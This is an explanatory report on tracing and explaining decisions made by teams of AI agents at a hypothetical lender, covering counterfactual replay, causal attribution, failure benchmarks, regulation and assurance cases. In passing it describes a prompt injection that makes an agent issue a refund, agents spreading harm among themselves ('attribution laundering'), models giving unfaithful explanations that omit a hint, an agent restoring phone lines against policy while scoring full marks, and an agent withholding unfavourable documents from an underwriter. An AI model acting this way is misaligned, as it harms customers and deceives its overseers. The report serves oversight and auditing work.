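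Holding everything else constant can also produce bad advice. The applicant may need a new job to earn 349 more, and if the lender requires six months with the same employer, they would then meet the ceiling but fail the employment rule. Wachter and colleagues suggest calculating linked changes together, such as changes in income and career.

Meeting the ceiling doesn't guarantee approval, so the lender can truthfully write in its letter only that the ceiling would no longer have prevented the loan. To write "we would have approved you", the lender has to know what its agents would have done.

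### Replaying a decision with one step changed

One way to find out is to run the agents again. In one version of the case, the intake agent corrects the income to 5,500, but the credit agent still reports a ratio of 46% and the lender refuses. To test whether the credit agent's message caused the refusal, software restores the system to its state just before that message, replaces 46% with 41.8%, and lets the agents continue.

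A single replay proves little because the agents' outputs are partly random. Suppose the compliance agent refuses this file 70% of the time, whatever the credit agent reports. A replay with the corrected message would still end in approval 30% of the time, and the lender might wrongly blame the credit agent. The lender should compare approval rates over many replays with the corrected message and many with the original. For an approval rate near 50%, the margin of error is about 22 percentage points after 20 replays and 10 points after 100.

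Canale and Soulis (2026) show in *ReplayRCA* why the replays with the original message are needed. They recorded agents failing at tasks in a simulated retailer's back office, then restarted each run from a random step with the agent's original action. Although nothing had changed, 27.7% of these continuations succeeded. Without this comparison, a diagnostic tool would get credit for such recoveries.

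Randomness also makes it harder to tell which step mattered. In an example from Shah's *Causal Agent Replay* (2026), a customer message contains a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, calls the refund tool and writes a polite confirmation. The tool call only carries out the decision made one step earlier. Shah's program tests each step by having the model choose again there and rerunning the later steps many times. But when the rerun starts at an early, harmless step, the model also makes the decisive choice again, so the harmless step appears to matter. The program therefore picks the latest step at which a new choice still measurably changes the outcome. Shah has validated this rule on small artificial examples with known answers.

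The method in *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (2026) removes some of the randomness by recording the random numbers a model used to pick each token and reusing them with an edited prompt, so that differences in the output come from the edit. To do this, a lender must control the software that runs the model, and a lender that rents its model usually doesn't.

### When two agents would each have refused

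Suppose a loan needs approval from both the credit agent and the compliance agent, and both refuse. If the lender replays the case with only one agent's answer changed to "approve", the other agent's refusal still blocks the loan, a situation called overdetermination. Under the "but for" test, an event is a cause only if the outcome would not have happened without it, so neither refusal counts as a cause.

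The test also fails in cases of preemption, where one cause takes effect before another that would have produced the same result. For example, the credit agent might refuse first and close the file, so the compliance agent, which would also have refused, never sees it. According to *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (2026), counterfactual explanations miss both patterns because they rely on "but for" reasoning.

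Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's remedy is to test whether the outcome depends on an event while holding certain other facts fixed. They published two definitions of an actual cause (a cause of one particular event), and Halpern later published a third (*A Dynamical View of the Question of Why*, 2024). Under the third, the fixed facts must keep their actual values (*A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation*, 2026).

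In the case of the closed file, the compliance agent issued no refusal. If we hold that fixed and change the credit agent's refusal to an approval, no agent refuses and the loan goes through, so the credit agent's refusal is a cause.

When both agents refuse, changing only one refusal leaves the outcome the same, but changing both reverses it. The cause is therefore the pair, and each refusal is part of it. Halpern notes in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015) that, under this definition, what we ordinarily call causes are often parts of causes. In *Audita*, Du and Chen (2026) also assign a degree of responsibility, which is 1 divided by the total number of events changed or held fixed, so each refusal gets one half.

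A badly behaved group of agents could exploit the weakness of the simple test by spreading a harmful act among themselves until no single agent makes a difference. Sardianos, Pla and colleagues (2026), in *HANSARD*, call this attribution laundering and propose an index to reveal it:

> (effect of removing all the agents − sum of the effects of removing each one alone) ÷ effect of removing all the agents

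If two agents could each cause the harm alone, removing both prevents it but removing only one does not, so the index is (1 − 0) ÷ 1 = 1. If the harm occurs only when both agents act, removing either prevents it, so the index is (1 − 2) ÷ 1 = −1. A high value suggests that the combination caused the harm.

None of these numbers is an objective measure of blame. Halpern writes that one cannot argue convincingly that a definition of causation is the right one, only that it is useful. Sardianos and colleagues cite an experiment in which no formal measure of responsibility consistently matched people's judgments.

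Responsibility also depends on what each agent was supposed to do. Du and Chen had a team of agents solve school mathematics problems, with one agent required to combine the others' answers by a set rule. Under their definitions, 138 of 145 failures had joint causes, which methods that identify a single culprit usually missed. When they changed only the written duties and kept the causal facts the same, who was found culpable changed in 69.8% of cases. At our lender, the compliance agent shares the blame for the outdated income only if its instructions require it to check the ratio.

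### How well can software find the decisive step?

Replaying every step many times can take a lot of computation, so researchers have tested whether a language model can find the cause by reading the trace. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the standard benchmark, Who&When, which contains 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems. For each failure, three experts identified the earliest mistake whose correction would have led to success, and the agent that made it. The best accuracy was 53.5% for naming the agent and 14.2% for naming the step.

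Later work has improved on both. In *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026) first traced how information and errors pass between steps, then asked a language model which of up to four candidate corrections would have prevented the failure. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) simply prompted newer models. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a second benchmark of 220 failures, which includes the agents' full inputs as well as their outputs. They also let one method rerun the system to test its diagnoses.

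| Source and method | Test | Agent correct | Step correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, best results | Who&When | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Liao and colleagues, GPT-4o with error tracing | Who&When, hand-built system | 74.1% | 32.8% |
| Zheng and colleagues, Opus 5 | Who&When, hand-built system | 82.1% | 35.7% |
| Chen and colleagues, full traces | Their own benchmark | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| Chen and colleagues, full traces and replay | Their own benchmark | 66.7% | 33.3% |

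The tests differ, so small gaps between rows mean little. Opus 5's percentages are also consistent with a test of only 28 cases. Still, the best methods identify the right agent most of the time but the right step only about a third of the time. The lender might therefore know that the credit agent went wrong but not which of its messages to correct.

A model's internal activity may also contain more of the answer than its output does. Zheng and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of Qwen 7B, a small model, using failures with known answers. On the benchmark's automatically built systems, the classifier found the right step in 47.6% of cases, while the model itself named it in at most 14.3%.

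Which step counts as the decisive mistake is partly a matter of convention. Zhang and colleagues' experts were unsure about 15% to 30% of their first labels. Chen and colleagues also use a different rule, under which a mistake isn't decisive if a later agent still has the job of catching it. In our outdated-income example, the decisive mistake would be the credit agent's message under Who&When's rule, but the compliance agent's failure to catch it under Chen and colleagues' rule, if that agent was supposed to check. A method could therefore give the same answer on both benchmarks and score well on one and badly on the other.

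A crude guess can also score well. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026), always naming the last step was correct 88% and 96% of the time on two sets of customer-service failures.

Canale and Soulis don't use labels. A model reads a failed run and proposes one replacement action, and its score is how much this raises the success rate compared with replaying the original action. The best of 13 models, Grok 4.7, raised it by 51.3 percentage points, though the differences between models were not statistically significant. For 5 of the 62 failures, no model found a repair. In one run, the agent had made an error in an e-mail to a customer. Seven models corrected the e-mail, and all five replays then succeeded, compared with one in five without the correction. Another model instead changed a refund in the previous step, and all five replays failed,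 though three in five had succeeded with the original refund.

This score measures whether a correction works, which is what someone fixing the system needs to know. It doesn't always identify the original cause, because a later action can make up for an earlier mistake.

Mulian, Galanti and colleagues (2026) developed *AgentFixer* at IBM. It combines 15 detectors, for faults such as badly formatted output and contradictory instructions, with two tools that look for root causes. They also compared failed traces with successful traces of the same task. In 12 of 26 pairs, the comparison gave a better explanation than the failed trace alone, and it never gave a worse one. They judged the explanations by reading them and didn't measure accuracy against known causes. The detectors also flagged many faults that caused no failure. Our lender could similarly compare a refused file with an approved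 one that has nearly the same figures.

All of these methods start from a failure, but our original applicant, at 46%, was correctly refused, so there is no mistake to find. To explain the refusal, the lender has to change facts in the file and see whether the decision changes.

### Does the agent's own explanation match the cause?

Asking the agent for its reasons would be much easier, but a language model can write a convincing explanation that isn't faithful, meaning that it doesn't describe what actually caused the action. To test faithfulness, *Project Ariadne* (2026) proposes replaying an agent's run, replacing one step of its written reasoning with a statement that contradicts it, and letting the agent continue from there. If the answer stays the same, the agent may not have relied on that step.

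In a related 2025 test, Anthropic researchers gave models questions with and without a hint and looked at cases where the hint changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning in only about 25% of those cases, and DeepSeek's R1 in about 39%. Newer models may do better, but a lender can't assume so without testing them.

The problem also affects models that explain another agent's actions. In *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents*, researchers fed false readings to an agent working with German power grid data. None of the language models' 30 explanations flagged the false data. When the agent took plainly wrong actions, the models justified them 80% to 95% of the time. These rates may not apply elsewhere, because the samples were small, the models were older (such as GPT-4o), and the prompt encouraged agreement.

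Sardianos and colleagues therefore store an agent's account of its reasoning as something to explain, not as evidence of what caused the decision. The lender can test an account by changing a fact that shouldn't matter. If an agent says it advised against an exception because the income was insecure, the lender can replay the file many times with a different postcode. If the agent then recommends the exception much more often, its stated reason was at best incomplete.

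For the debt ceiling, the lender can avoid the problem by taking the letter's reason directly from the code that applies the ceiling. The agent then only has to put that reason into readable English. The lender needs replay where an agent has discretion.

### What the law requires

In February 2025, the EU Court of Justice recognised a right to an explanation under the GDPR in case C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria. Wachter and colleagues had written in 2017 that the GDPR contained no legally binding right of this kind. In the case, a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth 10 euros a month after an automated credit check. The Court held that people can ask for an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every computing step is enough. It suggested that telling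 people how far different personal data would have changed the result could be enough, which is a counterfactual explanation.

This right covers decisions made solely by automated means that have legal or similarly significant effects. A decision may still be covered if a human signs it. In its 2023 SCHUFA ruling, the Court treated a credit score as an automated decision in itself where a lender relied heavily on it.

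Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on a high-risk AI system's output, even if the decision wasn't fully automated. It covers most of the high-risk systems listed in the Act, including those that assess people's creditworthiness. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then ask the organisation using the system to explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The article applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide this right.

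Under the Act's original timetable, Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the rules that define and govern high-risk systems, but not Article 86, so lenders need legal advice on when applicants can first use it.

In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires a lender that refuses credit to send an adverse-action notice, generally within 30 days of receiving a completed application. The notice must give the specific principal reasons for the refusal or tell the applicant how to request them, and the reasons must be the ones the lender actually considered. The lender doesn't have to explain how each factor counted against the applicant. One reason on the regulation's sample form, "Excessive obligations in relation to income", would fit our applicant.

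A counterfactual such as "debts of 2,150 would have met our 43% ceiling" provides much of what the Court described, if the ceiling actually decided the case. For Article 86, it covers a main element of the decision but not the AI's role, so the lender would have to add, for example, that agents collected the figures, code applied the ceiling and an underwriter declined to make an exception. For the American notice, it gives more numerical detail than the law requires, but the notice must still state the reason itself.

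A counterfactual calculated from the rule can also hide the real reason. Suppose an agent would have refused the applicant because of their postcode even if their debts had met the ceiling. "Debts 150 lower would have met the ceiling" is still true, but an applicant who paid off 150 would be refused again. This is another case of the problem of two sufficient causes, and only replays with lower debts would reveal it.

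### Keeping a decision replayable

An applicant may complain months later, when the agents, rules and data have all changed. So at the time of the decision, the lender has to save what a replay will need. For this, Sardianos and colleagues list the random seed, the settings for choosing tokens, a fingerprint of the exact model version and every tool response. During the replay, software returns the saved responses and doesn't contact the real tools. Otherwise the credit agent would fetch the applicant's current credit report, and the letter-writing agent might send a second refusal.

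The lender also needs the full text each agent received, the agent's instructions and the version of the rules. Many logs keep only what agents wrote. When Chen and colleagues removed the inputs and system descriptions from their traces, accuracy at finding the decisive step fell from 30% to 17%. A log should also show whether any entries are missing. Sardianos and colleagues number the entries in each channel, so a deleted message leaves a gap. These records contain personal data, so the lender's record-keeping and deletion duties apply to them too.

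Even complete records may not allow an exact replay. Du and Chen achieve one only with fixed model weights, fixed software and one request at a time, because processing several requests together can change how the arithmetic is rounded. Hosted models usually don't meet these conditions, so Du and Chen, like Shah, report how often the replayed actions match the recorded ones. If only 60% match when nothing has been changed, the lender should be cautious about attributing any difference to an edit.

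The supplier may also have withdrawn the model by then. A replay with its successor shows what the lender's current system would do, not why the old one refused the loan. The lender can reduce this risk by running a model whose weights it holds, or by getting the supplier to keep the old version available for as long as applicants can complain. If it does neither and the model is withdrawn, it can still recalculate the ceiling from the saved figures and the old rule, but it can no longer test what the agents would have done with them.

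## Would this evidence satisfy a regulator?

If our applicant takes the complaint to the lender's regulator, an examiner will probably ask about more than one loan, and the lender will have to show that it controls the whole system. The main rules for AI in European and American finance do not mention formal proof, so the lender has to present its proofs as evidence that it meets duties written in different terms.

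### What the rules ask for

The EU AI Act treats systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Under Article 9, the provider (the company that develops such a system or puts its name on it) must manage the system's risks throughout its life and test it against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" set in advance. The system must also keep logs automatically (Article 12), let people oversee it, override its output and stop it (Article 14), and reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy (Article 15). A lender that buys its agents has fewer duties, but it must still assign competent people to oversee them and must keep the logs for at least six months.

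None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the date to 2 December 2027 for credit assessment and other stand-alone uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Its preamble mentions the late preparation of technical standards. Systems already in use on the new date are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A lender that launches its agents in early 2027 might therefore stay exempt for some time, although replacing the language model could well count as a significant change.

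Providers of credit-assessment systems assess their own compliance, so they don't need an outside certificate. Article 8, reproduced in EdLaw's *Requirements for high-risk AI systems*, requires providers to take account of the "generally acknowledged state of the art". If proofs about ordinary software become routine, regulators may come to expect them.

In April 2026, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and two other US bank regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) defines a "model" as a complex quantitative method based on statistical, economic or financial theory. This excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules, so the guidance doesn't cover the lender's ceiling check. It doesn't cover the agents either, because it excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving".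 If the credit report includes a statistical score, that score may be the only part of our lender's system the guidance covers. The guidance isn't enforceable even where it applies, but Roval AI's *SR 26-2 lands* quotes a footnote that a bank's own governance should determine the controls for anything the guidance doesn't cover.

The OCC filled part of this gap on 4 November 2026 with a framework for its examiners. Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) reports that the framework's examples put real-time credit decisions in the highest of four risk tiers, and AI-assisted underwriting and messages that agents send to customers in the second. Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) adds that the framework sets no fixed controls for any tier and creates no new requirements.

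The National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* suggests that examiners may look for human approval of consequential decisions and records good enough to reconstruct an agent's significant actions. According to Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026), the OCC also recognises that validating a system once may not be enough if its outputs vary or a supplier can change it. Neither account mentions formal proof.

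FINRA, which oversees US brokerage firms, applies its existing rules whatever technology a firm uses. *GenAI*, a section of its 2026 oversight report, suggests testing, logs of prompts and outputs, a record of which model version a firm used and when, and regular human checks for errors. For agents, it suggests that firms consider how to track actions, restrict behaviour and decide where a human should be involved. A mortgage lender with no brokerage business isn't bound by any of this, but it could reasonably follow the same suggestions.

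US regulators are already asking whether banks can audit their agents' decisions and shut the agents down, according to *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026), a Reuters story in the Khaleej Times. PYMNTS's *Exam Prep* reports that state examiners may ask nonbank lenders for software inventories and records of recent platform changes.

### Which duties can a program check?

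Most of these duties have a part that a program can check and a part that needs judgment:

| Duty | A program can check that | A person has to judge whether |
|---|---|---|
| Logging | Every tool call has an entry, with no gaps in the numbering | The log covers the events that matter |
| Human oversight | An underwriter recorded a review before the letter went out | The underwriter understood the file and felt free to disagree |
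| Accuracy | The error rate on a named test is below a set limit | The limit is appropriate and the test resembles real applications |
| Risk management | Every listed risk has an owner and a dated test | The list is complete and the remaining risk is acceptable |
| Limits on agents | No agent has a tool outside its approved list | The list is right |

The part of a requirement that a program can check can be nearly worthless on its own. For example, an empty file passes a check that a log exists. As Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 6 — 49)* shows, Article 12 requires that the system be able to record events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications. Someone has to decide which events those are before a program can look for them.

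Fairness is harder because there are several reasonable definitions, and they conflict. Suppose a system refuses 80% of the loan applicants who would default and 10% of those who would repay, in every group. In a group of 100 where 10 would default, it refuses 8 who would default and 9 who would repay, so 47% of those refused would have defaulted. In a group of 100 where 40 would default, it refuses 32 who would default and 6 who would repay, so 84% of those refused would have defaulted. The system's error rates are the same in both groups, but a refused applicant from the first group is much more likely to be someone who would have repaid.

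The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed in 2017 that an imperfect system can't equalise all three of these percentages when the groups' default rates differ. The lender has to choose which ones to equalise, and a program can then check those.

### An assurance case for one rule

The lender needs to combine proofs, tests and judgments, and one way to do this is an assurance case. This is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use. Engineers have long written them for systems such as offshore platforms and railways, usually calling them "safety cases". The writer starts with one claim and splits it into smaller claims until a piece of evidence can support each one.

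For example, a lender might claim that it sends no refusal without human review. A refusal here is any message telling an applicant that the lender won't lend, and a review means an underwriter has read the current version of the file and recorded a decision.

| Claim | Evidence | Rests on |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Agents can reach applicants only through the letter tool | List of permitted network connections, and attempts to get round it | Test |
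| 2. The tool sends a letter marked "refusal" only if the current file has a recorded review | Proof about the tool's code | Proof |
| 3. Letters marked as something else never contain a refusal | 3,000 independent sample applications with none found | Test |
| 4. Only an underwriter's account can record a review | Proof about the access-control code | Proof |
| 5. The person using that account really reviews the file | Time spent per file, planted errors, interviews | Judgment |
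| 6. The software in use is the software in the proofs | Comparison of digital fingerprints at every start | Test |

Claims 1 and 3 are there because an agent can write a refusal in an e-mail meant to ask for a missing payslip. By the calculation used earlier for clean trials, the evidence for claim 3 shows with 95% confidence that this happens in at most about 0.1% of applications. The lender could replace this test with a proof by restricting agents to fixed templates for all letters except refusals.

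*Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (Huang, 2026) shows how to combine limits of this kind. If another claim rested on a test of the same size, the two limits would add up to 0.2% and the confidence would fall to 90%. A proved claim adds nothing to the total as long as its assumptions hold.

The whole case depends on claim 5, but there is no number for it. Steptoe reports that the OCC's framework considers whether reviewers have enough information, authority and practical ability to intervene. The lender could test the underwriter by planting wrong refusals in the queue. If the underwriter caught all 60 planted refusals, the true miss rate could still be about 5%, and real errors may be harder to spot than planted ones. On a day with 40 refusals, the underwriter, who can properly review only 20, might click through the rest, even though claims 1 to 4 would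 still be true.

Setting out the case this way also shows what the lender has to redo after a change. If it switches to a new language model, for example, it can keep the proofs for claims 2 and 4 but has to repeat the test for claim 3.

### A broken rule with full marks

Huang kept similar accounts for 456 recorded runs of a customer-service agent at a simulated telephone company. The runs come from τ²-bench, a successor to the benchmark used in the Concordat experiments. The agent ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025.

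In one run, the agent looks up a suspended phone line and reads that its contract ended on 31 January 2025. Company policy forbids restoring such a line. The agent gets an overdue bill paid, restores the line anyway and hands the customer over to a human. The benchmark gave this run full marks because it tested only for the hand-over. In 32 runs, the agent read that a contract had ended, and it restored the line in 30 of them. The benchmark counted 22 of those as successes.

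To see what else the score had missed, Huang added other methods one at a time:

| Method | Question | Runs flagged so far |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score | Was the outcome right? | 231 |
| Rule checker | Did the run break any of 19 policy rules? | 391 |
| Support check | Did the agent's own information support certain claims and actions? | 401 |
| Early-warning monitor | Does the run so far resemble earlier failures? | 407 |
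| Gate | Is the agent about to restore a line after reading that its contract has ended? | 407 |

The support check found a kind of error that the rules missed. An agent read twice that a customer had used 8.7 of 15 gigabytes, told the customer there was plenty left, and then sold a top-up for $2. It had checked both the usage and the price, as the rules required. An agent at our lender would make the same kind of error if it correctly calculated a ratio of 40% and then advised refusal because the debts were too high.

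The monitor's extra flags are less impressive than they look because it was trained on the benchmark's scores and largely reproduced them. It caught 161 of the 231 runs that the benchmark failed and none of the 30 forbidden restorations. If a lender trains its monitor on past decisions that its auditors passed, the monitor will tend to miss whatever the auditors missed, so agreement between the two is not independent confirmation.

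A low rate of wrong decisions doesn't show that agents rarely break rules either. Suppose at most 2% of applications end in a wrong decision, and at most another 1% end in the right decision after a broken rule. Then agents break a rule in at most 3% of applications. The 2% figure alone gives no useful limit, because agents might have broken a rule in every application they decided correctly.

The gate flagged no new runs, but it strengthened one claim. On replay, it rejected all 30 forbidden restorations. If every restoration call must pass through the gate, no forbidden restoration can happen after the agent has seen that the contract ended. This guarantee doesn't cover the original system, which still has 30 violations on record, and nobody knows what the agent would have done after being blocked.

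Repeating tasks also weakens the evidence that the agent follows a rule it never violated in 456 runs. The agent tried only 114 different tasks, four times each, so the 95% upper bound on the violation rate is 2.6%, rather than the 0.66% that 456 different tasks would give.

No method flagged the remaining 49 runs, which Huang does not count as evidence of compliance. None of the methods tested could detect an agent picking true facts in order to mislead. At the lender, an agent that wants an exception approved could send the underwriter every favourable document, all of them accurate, and leave out the letter about redundancies at the applicant's employer. The methods also can't detect a breach of an unwritten rule, or tell whether a contract has really ended when the records are wrong.

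A check for discrimination, such as replaying a file with a different postcode, compares two runs. Huang's logic describes one run at a time, so it can't express such a check without an extension.

These results cover one agent in one simulated business, and Huang used simple stand-ins for several of the methods. Many of the violations in the 407 flagged runs were minor, such as skipping a diagnostic step, so not all of those runs were serious failures.

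### What an outside review looks at

Bretton AI sells agents that check customers' identities, investigate possible money laundering and screen people against sanctions lists. The Paypers reports that Kaufman Rossin, a US accounting and advisory firm, has completed an independent validation of the agents. The reviewers examined the agents' governance, conceptual soundness, processing and outputs, including their accuracy and stability, whether people can trace their decisions, and how the company handles changes.

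Jason Chorlins of Kaufman Rossin approved of the way Bretton combines language models with fixed rules, structured outputs and mandatory human review before any final decision. Our lender's design is similar. The announcement gives no accuracy figures and doesn't mention formal proof. Banks typically use reviews like Chorlins's for their risk models, so Bretton has borrowed a practice from guidance that now excludes agents.

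A lender that bought these agents could use the validation in its assurance case, mostly as expert judgment that the design is sensible. It would still have to show that its own installation cannot send a refusal by any other route, and that its underwriters read the files.

### How good is the published evidence?

The lender might also want to cite research, but Dantas and colleagues gave seven of the field's nine main findings the lowest certainty rating. They used GRADE, a system from medicine, in which that rating means further studies are likely to produce substantially different figures. Of the 38 studies they reviewed, they rated the risk of bias low in 6, moderate in 14 and high in 12. The other 6 made no testable claim about verification.

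The review itself has weaknesses. It took ten days, and one reviewer did the original screening. Three authors later repeated the search and agreed well (0.81 on a scale where 1 is perfect), but the team didn't keep its individual full-text screening records.

Its warning has proved right at least once, since newer models translate planning problems far better than its figures suggest. An examiner should give little weight to a published percentage unless the lender has measured the same thing on its own system. But the grades apply to measurements, so a theorem that Lean has checked doesn't need a second study. Someone only needs to check that its assumptions fit.

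### Should regulators ask for proof?

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, by Dalrymple and colleagues, sets a much higher standard than an assurance case with a few proofs in it. For AI that could do great harm, it calls for a guarantee, built from a model, a specification and a proof, that covers the system's effects on the outside world. The guarantee can be quantitative, for instance that the probability of a given harm stays below a stated limit.

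Andrew Dickson replied in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that such a proof needs a complete set of symbolic rules for physics, chemistry and biology, which doesn't exist. Even with those rules, nobody could measure the starting conditions accurately enough to derive strong guarantees about the real world. Specifications have a similar problem, since "causes no harm" would have to be defined in terms of the model.

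Supporters can answer that a model doesn't have to be complete. It can include probabilities for what its builders don't know, and engineers already rely on simplified models of bridges and aircraft. Nora Ammann, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, defended the programme in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). On this view, every guarantee is relative to a model, and the model only has to be good enough for its intended use. Writing the model down also lets outsiders criticise its assumptions, which is difficult when they are hidden in a choice of tests.

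Proofs about software have also become much cheaper to produce since Dickson wrote, as Claude's work on open-source libraries shows. This removes much of the objection about cost, but it doesn't make a model more accurate.

Huang proves a small version of Dickson's point. If two situations produce the same records but the facts differ, no checker that uses only the records can be right about both. For example, without further information, no amount of computing power will let a checker distinguish a genuine payslip from a good forgery with the same figures.

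The dispute is sharpest over dangers such as engineered diseases, where a useful model would have to include a lot of biology. Most of the lender's rules are easier to model. A regulator could reasonably ask for a proof that a review came before a letter, because that depends almost entirely on software that the lender controls and can describe exactly. But an applicant's claim to earn 5,000 a month depends on facts outside that software, so the regulator would do better to ask how often the lender confirms salaries with employers and how many forged payslips its agents caught in the last test.
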